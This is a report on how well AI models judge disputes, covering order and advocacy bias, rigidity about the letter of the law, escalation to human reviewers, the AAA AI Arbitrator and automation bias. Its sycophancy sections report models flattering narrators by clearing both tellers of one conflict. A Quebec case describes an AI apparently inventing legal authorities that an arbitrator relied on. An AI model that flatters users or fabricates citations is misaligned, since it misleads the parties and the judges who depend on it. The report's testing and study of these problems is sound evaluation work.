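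The number of arguments in a submission may influence an AI judge's decision. The small Qwen3-8B model, with reasoning switched on, sided with whoever made more separate arguments 59% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only 43% to 45% of the time. A party who knew which model was judging could pad or trim a submission accordingly. The pattern could be a coincidence, since the advocates also differed in other ways, but it is easy to check for before using a particular model.

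This matters for proposals to have models debate a case before another model, because debate can help only if the judging model can recognise the better argument.

### Sympathy and the letter of the law

Sympathetic facts seem to sway models much less than arguments do. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). Its four versions varied how sympathetically the defendant was portrayed and whether the lower court had followed precedent.

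Like law students who had taken part in the same experiment, GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model act more like a judge, but none worked. The comparison relies on few judges, since 31 were split among four versions, leaving about eight for each. The judges' results were published in the 2010s and might have been in GPT-4o's training data, but if it had copied them, it would have sided with the judges.

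The same pair's second paper, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. Each had to decide which place's law applied in a case where a driver gave a friend a lift and the friend was hurt in an accident. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* explains that different versions of the case varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a fixed rule or a looser standard. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, and the judges did so 52% of the time.

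*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) found a similar rigidity on a much larger scale. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with short invented cases and about 50,000 decisions. The people balanced the rule against what seemed just, while the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking the models for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. Asking them to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

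One reading is that the AI judges are doing the job properly, because a defendant's likeability has no bearing on whether the lower court applied the law correctly. The accident experiment supports this reading better than the war crimes one. If the human judges had been using discretion the law allowed them, they should have departed from the expected result much more often under the loose standard than under the fixed rule. According to a passage of the paper quoted on Hacker News, they followed the law more often under the rule, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Posner has said that some judges got the facts or the law wrong.

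The other reading is that judges know something the written law leaves out. Rules are drafted in advance and sometimes produce results their drafters would not have wanted. Posner made this point in an April 2026 lecture. He notes in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* that law students are rigid too, and asks, "Would you want law students to be judges?" He argues that models learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influenced the judges. A Washington Post column, excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, suggested that the judges' fallibility and their wisdom might be the same thing.

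The right reading depends on what the parties wanted. People who bet on a prediction market generally want the rule applied as written, and making an exception for a trader who misread it would be unfair to whoever took the other side. A small builder who missed a notice deadline by a day, after the client had told him not to worry, has a good claim to a more flexible reading. An AI judge that applies rules rigidly is a poor choice for his dispute unless the rules cover that situation.

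Katz and Zamir's results also show that the models followed the instruction they received rather than the law as such. Whoever writes the prompt may therefore decide many cases by choosing between "decide according to the contract" and "reach a fair result". The parties should see the instruction and agree to it beforehand.

The choice of model can matter as much as the instruction it is given. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on whether to break a contract when a better deal comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. When not assigned a lawyer's role, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9% of the time. Both models were highly consistent, although they were giving advice, not judging. Katz and Zamir, who also found much less random variation in models than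 in people, discuss the drawbacks of such consistency. One is that a consistent machine repeats the same mistake in every similar case, whereas human judges' mistakes vary from judge to judge.

A larger study suggests that pleas for sympathy may backfire. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. The verdict stayed the same in 68% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the model. For 15 of the 20 models, the statement made verdicts harsher on average. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a harsher verdict in 14% of cases and a more lenient one in 8%.

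Some of the changes are probably noise, because GPT-5.5 became harsher in 9.0% of cases and more lenient in 8.8%, as would be expected from random variation. Wu also gave every juror a personal background and a political leaning, and both affected the verdicts, so the results may not carry over to a model that is only told to judge.

### Telling the same story from each side

In private quarrels, a chatbot usually gets only one person's account, such as when someone describes an argument with a flatmate and asks who was right. Nobody has established the correct answer, but a tester can submit the same story again as the flatmate would tell it. If the chatbot clears the narrator of blame both times, it is favouring whoever tells the story.

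Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) built this test for *ELEPHANT*, a study of social sycophancy, which they define as protecting a user's self-image more than is warranted. They took 1,591 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers to judge them. Readers had decided that each writer was not at fault. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's point of view. The models then read the two versions separately and could answer only that the writer was at fault or was not.

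On average, the 11 models cleared both tellers in 48% of the pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash each did so in 15%, GPT-5 in 22%, GPT-4o in 40% and the small Llama-3-8B in 68%. Chatbot training may partly explain this. Cheng and colleagues examined datasets that developers use to teach models which replies people prefer, and found that the preferred replies were more validating and less direct than the rejected ones.

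The score counts only the pairs in which the model clears both tellers, so a model that blamed everyone who asked would score zero, the best possible result. A model that ignored the story and answered "not at fault" at random 70% of the time would score 49%, about the same as the average in the study. Testers need to count all four combinations of answers to tell these cases apart.

*Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week student project, found that 52% of the rewritten stories had lost important details. If a rewrite leaves out the worst thing the wrongdoer did, clearing him may be the right answer. Keeping only the faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, a large correction that still left most of the effect. Wang also found that DeepSeek R1, which reasons before it answers, cleared both sides 49% of the time, compared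 with 66% for DeepSeek V3.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran the test on newer models in spring 2026, using 1,000 of the pairs. They compared the chat apps that the public uses with the direct access that developers and most researchers use. The app figures below are averages of three runs.

| Model | Cleared both tellers, developer access | Cleared both tellers, chat app |
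|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 38% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82% | 43% |

Three of the four were much more sycophantic in the app than through developer access, while DeepSeek was much less so. Companies add their own instructions and other features to their apps, which may explain the gaps, but the study couldn't identify the cause. Testing DeepSeek through developer access would have overestimated the app's rate by 39 points. All these rates may be somewhat too high, because they come from the same kind of rewritten stories that Wang criticised. That wouldn't explain the differences between the columns, since both used the same stories.

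Changing only how a story is told can also change the verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) altered the telling of 2,939 posts from the same forum but kept the writer's side of the conflict. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Trivial edits, such as different weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts, within the 4% to 13% that changed when they reran the same text. Retelling the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, changed 24.3%. The models had five verdicts to choose from, so some of these changes were small, such as from blaming the other person to blaming nobody.

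Writers who tried to influence the verdict by adding that they had done nothing wrong often found that it backfired, and adding that friends thought they had overreacted increased the blame. How the researchers asked for the verdict affected it more than anything in the story. They varied whether the explanation came before or after the verdict, where the instructions appeared, and whether there were any instructions. Only 35.7% of the verdicts were the same under all three arrangements they compared.

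*What Did They Mean?* (2026), a much smaller study, found a similar pattern in unequal relationships. In ambiguous conflicts between a teacher and a student, the models sided with the narrator in four of nine first-person accounts and in none of nine third-person ones. Eighteen answers are too few to establish much. In 63 of the study's 72 answers, the model used words like "maybe" but still built its reply around one interpretation, so a cautious tone doesn't show that it has considered the other side.

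Cheng and colleagues found that rewriting the story in the third person lowered GPT-4o's rate of clearing both sides only from 40% to 35%, and didn't lower Llama-3.3-70B's at all. It is better to get both people's accounts because, as Suttle and Lillis point out, when two parties argue before a model, there is no single user for it to please. If the other person won't take part, the model should at most give advice, and do so carefully, since flattering verdicts can make people less willing to apologise.

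### Swap tests to run before use

Suppose a company wants a model to rule on disputes over late building work. In one case, the builder blames a flood, and the client wants compensation for six weeks' delay. The tester should collect about 100 cases like this, including plenty of close ones, and run them through the product the parties will use.

The first step is to run every case twice without changing anything. The share of rulings that differ is the noise rate, and every result below has to be compared with it. If 15% of rulings in 100 cases change when the arguments are reordered, the margin of error is about 7 points, so with a noise rate of 11% the result isn't evidence that order matters.

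The next test swaps the order of the submissions, putting the client's before the builder's and changing nothing else. If the ruling changes more often than the noise rate, the model is unstable or favours the first or second position. Counting how often the party placed first wins will show which. In live use, it is still worth running each case in both orders and sending it to a person if the rulings differ.

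Swapping the advocates takes more work. A strong writer and a weak one, or a newer and an older model, each write a submission for both sides of every case. The tester runs each case with the strong submission for the builder and the weak one for the client, and then the other way round. If the same party wins both times, advocacy didn't decide the case. To get Suttle and Lillis's score, the tester counts the cases that the strong writer won from both sides, subtracts the number that the weak writer won from both sides, and divides the result by twice the total number of cases. Because each writer argues both sides, the score doesn't depend on who happened to get the better one. A high score isn't necessarily a problem, and the tester needs to check what the strong submissions contained before treating it as one. If a ruling changed because a submission mentioned the relevant clause, that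 is a success. Where possible, the people whom the model would replace should judge the same submissions, because without their score it is hard to say whether the model's is too high.

If an AI judge will ever hear from only one party, testers should also vary who describes the dispute. They can write each dispute twice, once as the builder would tell it and once as the client would, and have someone who hasn't seen the rulings check that both versions contain the same facts. They can then count how often the model sides with the narrator in both versions, and how often it sides with the narrator in neither.

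Testers can next change facts that shouldn't matter. They might give the builder a sick child, change the names, move the site to another town, or rewrite a polished account in clumsy English. They should change one thing at a time, and both sides should agree beforehand that it is irrelevant, since the builder's illness, for example, might matter if the contract excuses delays for illness. Testers should also reword the instructions. If "decide under the contract" and "decide fairly under the contract" produce different winners, the parties need to choose between them before a dispute arises.

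A model that always ruled for the client would pass nearly all of these tests, so testers also need to change some facts that should matter. They can move the flood to a date after the deadline, or add a clause that excuses delays caused by flooding, and check that the ruling fits the changed case. They can also add a good argument that settles the case and, in another run, a confident argument that relies on a clause the contract doesn't contain. The model should accept the good argument and reject the invented one, whichever side makes it and wherever it appears.

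## Choosing when the machine rules and when people do

Once an automated judge has passed its tests, someone must decide which rulings it makes. It can rule on everything, or a person can rule first and the machine can check only the rulings that are challenged. The machine can also rule first and escalate a case, meaning pass it to a person, when its answer is too uncertain.

| | Machine rules alone | Person rules, machine checks on challenge | Machine rules, people take doubtful cases |
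|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate or nearly so | Immediate, plus about 15 seconds per challenge in baseball | Quick for clear cases, but as slow as the people for the rest |
| Cost | The system and its operators | The system and all the human officials | The system, plus people for part of the caseload |
| Errors that remain | All the machine's errors | Human errors that nobody challenges, and machine errors on challenged calls | Errors the machine makes confidently, and people's errors on hard cases |
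| Who gets the blame | Whoever runs the system | The official, and the party who failed to challenge | Whoever set the cut-off, and the people who rule on doubtful cases |

### Baseball's challenge system

Under MLB's 2026 rules, each team starts a game with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge. He must tap his cap or helmet and say that he is challenging immediately after the call, without help from coaches or teammates. A team that enters an extra inning with no challenges left gets one for that inning. Players can't challenge while a position player (someone who doesn't normally pitch) is pitching.

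The whole process takes about 15 seconds. Baseball's older video reviews averaged 85 seconds in 2026, according to KSL.

The table compares the mid-June count from Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* with the end-of-season totals from KSL and from the Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026).

| Who challenged | Challenges by mid-June | Calls overturned | Challenges, full season | Calls overturned |
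|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catchers | 2,296 | 59.4% | 5,610 | 59% |
| Batters | 2,064 | 47.4% | 4,765 | 49% |
| Pitchers | 92 | 34.8% | 182 | 40% |
| All | 4,452 | 53.3% | 10,557 | 54% |

In baseball, catchers are the best at challenging ball and strike calls because they watch the pitch from directly behind the plate. As a result, about 59% of the corrected calls favored the fielding team. A challenge system corrects more of the mistakes that hurt the side better at spotting them. In a dispute over money, the party with the better lawyer would probably have that advantage.

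A player doesn't need to be sure that the umpire was wrong. MLB's statistics site treats a lost challenge as costing a team about 0.2 runs, and Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation* uses this to work out how confident a player should be. If overturning the call would gain *v* runs and the player's chance of being right is *p*, a challenge pays when *pv* is greater than 0.2(1 − *p*). That means *p* must be greater than

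0.2 / (0.2 + *v*)

A player should challenge a call worth 0.05 runs only if he is at least 80% sure of winning. The threshold falls to 40% for a call worth 0.3 runs and to 25% for one worth 0.6. A team that follows this rule will lose many of its challenges, but they are still worth making.

### Why the overturn rate is not the umpires' error rate

The overturn rate is the share of challenged calls that the machine reversed, while the umpires' error rate is the share of all their ball and strike calls that were wrong. Players challenge a small and unusual selection of calls. In the first three weeks of the season they challenged about one in 39, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*.

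FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* reports that umpires got 92.83% of ball and strike calls right in 2025, the last season before challenges. They missed 10.9 calls per game. If they missed as many in 2026, challenges reversed about a fifth of the mistakes, or roughly 2.3 per game, and left about 8.6 standing. This estimate is rough because the definition of a strike changed between the two seasons. Umpire Scorecards, which grades umpires on their calls before any challenge, warns that its accuracy figures for the two years aren't comparable.

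The overturn rate also depends on how willing players are to risk a challenge. In the 2026 season, it was 61% over the first three innings and 40% in the ninth, when teams have little reason to save a challenge. By mid-June, teams with both challenges left in the ninth had won 36% of their challenges in that inning, compared with 46% for teams with one left. Challenges to the first pitch of a turn at bat succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 38% for pitches thrown with three balls and two strikes, when the call decides the turn. Most of that difference is probably due to players taking more chances when more depends on the call, though umpires may also concentrate harder on those pitches.

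For the same reason, the overturn rate is a poor way to rank umpires. Suppose one umpire makes three blatant mistakes in a game, and players challenge all three and win. His overturn rate is 100%. Another makes 15 close mistakes, and players challenge eight of his calls and win four. His rate is 50%, although he made five times as many mistakes. KSL lists overturn rates for individual umpires from 42% to 66%, but these rates don't show which umpires are more accurate.

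Players' success rates are misleading too. J.T. Realmuto, the catcher in the playoff game that ended on a challenge, won 81% of his challenges in 2026, the best rate among regular catchers. But he challenged only 27% of the wrong calls he could have overturned, and Baseball Savant rated him the least valuable challenger of any catcher. His Philadelphia teammate Bryce Harper won 45% and lost more challenges than any other batter, yet he corrected 66% of the wrong calls he could have challenged, the highest share of any hitter with at least ten challenges. Anyone running a challenge system should publish the share of wrong rulings that get corrected. Calculating it requires checking unchallenged rulings as well, which is easy in baseball because cameras track every pitch.

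### Who gets the blame for an uncorrected call

In June, the Dodgers' Freddie Freeman struck out on a pitch he thought was a ball. He couldn't challenge the call because his teammate Andy Pages had used the team's last challenge moments earlier on a clear strike. Pages lost another challenge in the opening game of a playoff series in October, and the manager, Dave Roberts, banned him from making any more. Roberts also blamed himself for not raising the subject before the game, the Los Angeles Times reported.

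Defector's *For Now, ABS Makes Good Theater* predicted this early in the season. A team wronged by an umpire's mistake can now have it corrected, and if the team has used up its challenges, that is its own fault. This may be good for umpires, who have to accept public corrections but get less of the blame for the mistakes that remain.

This is a slightly odd way to assign blame, though, because the umpire made the call that Freeman objected to and the cameras had already measured the pitch. The league doesn't use the measurement unless a player with a challenge left asks for it. That is acceptable in a game, where knowing when to challenge can be another skill, but it would be hard to defend in a benefits office that could see its own mistake and let it stand because the claimant had run out of objections.

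### Why baseball kept its umpires and tennis dropped its line judges

MLB tried full automation in the minor leagues, with the system telling the umpire what to call on every pitch. It then polled players and field staff in Triple-A, the level just below the majors. According to Michigan Public (2025), 8% preferred full automation, 54% preferred challenges and 38% preferred human umpires alone. So 92% wanted a person to make the first call, 62% wanted some use of the machine, and only challenges satisfied both majorities. That preference weighed heavily in the league's choice, but the four players on the committee that approved the challenge system split three to one. The Yankees outfielder Austin Slater told Newsday that this split reflected votes held around the league.

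If its measurements are good, the machine would have been more accurate, since it could also have corrected the eight or nine mistakes per game that challenges seem to leave. But most of those mistakes are hard to see. On pitches more than a ball's width from the edge of the zone, umpires were right 99.73% of the time in 2025, missing about one call every four games. On closer pitches they were right 82.2% of the time. The league gave up some accuracy on pitches that few spectators could judge, and kept a way to reverse the blatant errors that people remember. Players don't always use it. In that same October game, Mookie Betts of the Dodgers struck out on a pitch clearly outside the zone, looked at the umpire in astonishment and walked away without challenging.

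Tennis first used machines to check line judges' calls and later to make the calls. From 2006, players at leading tournaments could request a Hawk-Eye check of a line judge's call, usually until they had been wrong three times in a set. The US Open replaced most of its line judges with live machine calls in 2020, when the pandemic made it useful to have fewer people on court. The Australian Open used live machine calls on every court in 2021, and Wimbledon followed in 2025. Defector's argument for full automation is that if a machine can easily correct human mistakes, and should, there is little point in having a person make them first.

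That argument is stronger in tennis than in baseball, for mostly practical reasons. A line judge only calls lines, so a live system can replace the whole crew. A plate umpire also rules on swings, batters hit by pitches and plays at home plate, so he would still be needed if a machine called every pitch. A wrong "out" call in tennis stops the rally, and a successful challenge can't show who would have won it, so players often had to replay the point. A ball or strike call usually comes after the action is over and is simple to change. Tennis line judges and cameras also judged the same painted line, whereas baseball's umpires had been calling a rounder zone than the machine's rectangle, so automating every pitch would have changed the game more.

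What tennis lost was a backup. When Wimbledon's system was off during Pavlyuchenkova's match, there was no line judge to call the ball out.

### Passing doubtful cases to people

A party has to notice a mistake to challenge it, whereas escalation depends on being able to tell from the machine's output which answers are likely to be wrong. Kota tested whether this is possible with three language models on 1,189 settled Kalshi bets, using the models' agreement and the confidence score, from 0 to 1, that each gave with its answer.

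Combining the three models' answers did little by itself to improve accuracy. The best single model matched Kalshi's settlement on 82.4% of the bets, a simple majority vote on 82.9%, and a vote that gave more weight to confident answers on 83.4%. If the models had made their mistakes independently, a majority vote should have been right about 91% of the time. But the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical mistakes.

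Kota also had the models debate. Each answered alone, then read the other two models' reasoning without knowing which model had written it, and could change its answer. Accuracy was only 76.1%. Kota concludes that confident but mistaken reasoning led other models to abandon correct answers.

The study's counts don't support that as the main explanation. Only 88 of the 3,567 individual answers changed during the debate, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The debate arrangement got about 87 fewer bets right than the weighted vote, so even if all 45 bad changes had each made a bet wrong, they would explain only about half the gap. The models must have done worse before they read each other's reasoning, although the first round was supposed to be the same as the ordinary test. Something else probably differed between the two runs. A safer conclusion is that debate didn't help.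 When the models disagreed at first, the final answer was right only a little over half the time, whether or not the debate brought them to agreement.

Disagreement among the three models was a useful warning. When all three gave the same answer, it was right 88.3% of the time, compared with 57.8% when they split. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy only when the models agreed. They were right on 97.9% of the 563 bets where they were unanimous and their average confidence was high, but on only 75.4% of those where they were unanimous and less confident.

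The 97.9% may be a little high, because Kota set the confidence cut-off at 0.91, the median for these same bets, and didn't test it on new ones. The figure also rests on just 12 errors, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 4%. The share of cases a machine can settle confidently will also vary. The models did much better on sports than on companies, so a market in company bets should expect to send more than half of them to people.

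### What escalation saves per 1,000 disputes

Suppose a market has 1,000 disputes like the ones in Kota's test. If the machine settles all of them by weighted vote, it gets about 166 wrong. If it settles only the unanimous, confident ones, it rules on about 470 and gets about 10 wrong. The other 156 errors are among the remaining 530 disputes, of which the machine would get only about 71% right.

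If people rule on those 530 instead and get 5% wrong, they make about 27 errors, and the total falls from 166 to about 37.

People would do even better by ruling on everything if they almost never erred on the easy cases. With a 1% error rate on those 470 cases, they would make about 5 errors instead of the machine's 10, for a total of about 32 across all cases. But avoiding those 5 errors would take 470 more human rulings, and more time. Kota puts the cost of an automated settlement at about half a cent. The token holders who vote on disputed Polymarket bets take 48 to 96 hours, and under escalation nearly half the traders would be paid without that wait.

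### When people also find the hard cases hard

The 5% assumed in that example may well be too low. Cases reach people because they are difficult, so people's usual error rate is the wrong one to use. Baseball umpires, for example, were wrong on 7.2% of all pitches in 2025, but on 17.8% of those within a ball's width of the edge of the strike zone. Deciding bets is a different job, but if people's errors followed the same pattern, a planner who used the overall rate would expect 48 errors per 1,000 disputes and get 104.

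| People's error rate on the 530 doubtful cases | Their errors | Total errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27 | 37 |
| 10% | 53 | 63 |
| 17.8%, like umpires on close pitches | 94 | 104 |
| 29.4% | 156 | 166 |
| 40% | 212 | 222 |

The machine would get about 29% of the doubtful cases wrong, so escalating them to people reduces errors only if people get fewer than that wrong. If people do worse than the machine, the market is paying for decisions that increase errors.

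Whether people reach 5% or 29% depends on why the machine had trouble. On Kota's S&P 500 bet, the models had only old forecasts to go on, while a person could look up the index in a minute. But a person given the bet on Zelenskyy's suit would face the same vague word as the machine, and more research wouldn't help much. Testers should therefore measure people's accuracy on a sample of the cases the machine would escalate. The people should decide without seeing the machine's answer, because otherwise they may just approve it, as can also happen with human sign-off.

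The doubtful cases fall into two groups. Per 1,000 disputes, the models would agree without much confidence on about 350 and would be wrong on 86 of those (25%). They would split on about 180, and a majority vote would be wrong on 76 of those (42%). If people err 5% of the time, having them rule on the split cases prevents about one error for every three rulings, compared with one for every five on the low-confidence cases. A market that couldn't afford all 530 human rulings should have people rule on the split cases first.

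If people were wrong 30% of the time in both groups, they would still prevent about 22 errors on the split cases, but they would add about 19 on the others. The market should then escalate only the split cases. In general, a group of cases should go to people only if people make fewer errors on it than the machine does.

No cut-off will catch a mistake that all the models make confidently. One bet was on whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The bill had become law, and the search results put the cuts at about $825 billion, but all three models answered "No" because the results didn't show that it had become law.

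The market could also have people check a random sample of the confident rulings. At an error rate of 2%, they would find only about one mistake in 50 checks. Sampling can show whether the machine is getting worse, but traders who lost money on mistakes outside the sample would have to notice them and object.

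## Making human approval of AI-drafted decisions count

With human sign-off, a machine drafts each decision and a person approves and issues it. This involves a person in every case, not just the doubtful ones, but that person usually sees the machine's answer before forming their own. An arbitrator who signs every draft without question gives the rulings official force but does not improve their accuracy.

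### How the AI Arbitrator works

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. The service now also covers commercial disputes of the same kind, according to the AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), which took effect on 18 February, require both parties to opt in. The claimant pays $2,500, which covers the human arbitrator's pay and the AAA's administration, and a counterclaim costs another $2,500. If the respondent declines, the claimant gets a refund. If the parties had already agreed to bring the case to the AAA, it then goes through the AAA's ordinary process.

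| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | Do the parties see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to the process | Respondent | 10 business days | Yes |
| Claim, response and reply | Parties | 10 business days each | Yes |
| Summaries of the case | AI drafts, parties comment | Set for each case | Yes |
| Analysis of the key issues | AI drafts, arbitrator comments | Within the 5 days below | No |
| Draft award | AI | Within the 5 days below | No |
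| Final award | Human arbitrator | 5 business days after the parties' comments are due | Yes |

There is no hearing, and neither the AI nor the arbitrator may consider anything outside the parties' submissions. The AI picks the arbitrator from the AAA's roster, though a party can object, for example because of bias. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft. After signing the award, they can correct only clerical and calculation errors.

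The AAA says on its public page that the tool doesn't make case decisions on its own. Under its rules, however, the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which a human then reviews. The rules describe the AI's role more accurately, because a draft award names a winner.

The parties can correct the AI's account of what they argued, but they never see its analysis or the draft award, so they can't correct its reasoning. If the AI misreads a clause about delays, only the arbitrator can catch the mistake before the award is final. Showing the parties the draft would probably reopen the argument, but each side would have a strong motive to find the errors that hurt it.

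The arbitrator has little time to review the AI's draft. The AI's analysis, the draft and the review must all fit into five business days, although the arbitrator can read the submissions earlier. The $2,500 fee also limits the review. At an assumed rate of $400 an hour, the whole fee would pay for a little over six hours of an arbitrator's time, with nothing left for the AAA.

The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its construction awards, annotated by people, according to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026). Omer Er, a lawyer quoted in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), worries that these awards carry past arbitrators' biases and offer little guidance on new arguments. Construction awards also provide little evidence of how well the system will handle commercial cases.

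### Savings and case numbers

The AAA claims that the tool cuts costs by 35% to 45% and time by 20% to 25%. McKinsey's *Modernizing a 100-year-old business model with AI* gives similar figures and a goal of handling ten times as many cases, but McKinsey helped build the tool.

These figures predate any actual award. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reported in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the tool had not issued one by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. In May, National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) attributed the savings to early testing. The AAA's page now attributes much the same numbers to "early results" but gives no count of cases or awards, so outsiders can't tell whether any of the savings come from real disputes.

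*Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the AAA has also said cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of 40% to 50%, which is about twice the other claim. If both sides use all the time the rules allow, a case takes at least nine weeks even without a counterclaim, so the shorter times depend on people filing early.

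### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

On 22 April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award in which the arbitrator had relied on nonexistent legal authorities, apparently invented by an AI system (*Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*, 2026 QCCS 1360). This seems to be the first time a state court has set aside an AI-drafted award, according to *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, an article on Wolters Kluwer's arbitration blog.

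The dispute was about money owed to the Centre de Santé Osman, which housed adults for Santé Québec, a public health authority. ARIHQ, an association representing such providers, had negotiated an agreement that required written notice of any dispute within 90 days. In 2021 Osman asked for retroactive payments and Santé Québec refused. Nearly three years later ARIHQ gave notice of a claim for about C$1,225,000. Santé Québec replied that the deadline had long passed. The arbitrator agreed, ruled that the 90-day limit was valid and dismissed the claim.

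ARIHQ and Osman asked the court to annul the award. They argued that a contract couldn't shorten the three years the law allowed for a claim. They also argued that the arbitrator had broken the agreed procedure, because there was strong evidence that AI had drafted his award. Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure allows annulment when an arbitrator doesn't follow the procedure, but Sheehan held that the violation must be serious enough to undermine the integrity of the process.

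Sheehan reasoned that people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a reasoned decision from that person, so the arbitrator can't delegate the core of the job. He accepted that AI can be useful, but listed risks including invented sources, hidden biases and breaches of confidentiality. Lawyers must check their sources too, but he held arbitrators and judges to a stricter duty because a ruling's legitimacy depends on the decision-maker's own reasons. The invented cases and commentary were central to the reasons this arbitrator gave. Sheehan concluded that the arbitrator had effectively delegated his authority and failed to verify the result. He gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

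The judgment doesn't forbid arbitrators to use AI. An award might survive if the arbitrator had checked that the authorities were real, or if the invented ones had played only a minor part. The finding about AI also doesn't show that the arbitrator was wrong about the deadline.

Sheehan reasonably inferred delegation from the false citations, since anyone who had tried to read the cases would have found that they didn't exist. But false citations expose only careless delegation. An arbitrator could sign a draft full of genuine citations without thinking about the case at all. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone would detect this, and the final award alone probably won't reveal it. False citations could also come from an arbitrator who decided the case properly, then asked a chatbot for supporting authorities and checked them badly. It is less clear that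 he would have delegated the decision.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. A reviewer can miss something the draft left out, or accept a wrong statement despite having the evidence against it. Both mistakes are easy to make with a fluent draft, because the reviewer starts from the draft's list of issues and has to think of a reason to disagree.

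Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experienced professionals too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

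A language model can mislead people who have all the evidence in front of them. For *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. The consultants could solve it by comparing a spreadsheet with interview notes, but those who used the model were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it. Newer models would make fewer such mistakes, but people would not necessarily be better at spotting the ones that remain.

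Arbitrators might be worse at catching errors in AI drafts when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures resembling luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did. Reading an award is a different task, but an arbitrator who has approved fifty good drafts may well read the next one less carefully.

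The evidence on judges is more encouraging, though it involves scores and recommendations rather than drafts. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai et al., 2023) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge deciding on bail received an algorithm's assessment of the defendant in randomly chosen cases. The assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. This result may not carry over to the AI Arbitrator, because a judge can easily disregard a score, whereas rejecting a finished ruling means writing another one.

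Arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't, according to the American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026). They may have learned that it works, or they may use it because they already trusted it. Either way, people who often review AI drafts may be less suspicious of them than people who rarely do.

### Courts that draft with AI

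Courts have divided the work between AI and judges in different ways. The local court in Frankfurt tested a system called Frauke on claims by airline passengers, which are numerous and similar. Frauke extracted details such as the flight and the length of the delay. After judges had decided the outcome, it helped them assemble a ruling from standard passages. In 2024 the Intermediate People's Court in Shenzhen, China, introduced a language model that drafts judgments for its judges. China's Supreme People's Court had declared in 2022 that AI may assist judges but not decide cases.

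The Frankfurt arrangement is safer in one respect. If the judge chooses the outcome first, a bad draft can misstate the reasons but is less likely to change who wins. Colombia's Constitutional Court relied on a similar distinction in 2024, when it reviewed a ruling on an autistic child's medical costs that quoted answers from ChatGPT. It found no violation of due process because the judge had reached his decision before consulting the chatbot. It also urged judges to be open about using AI.

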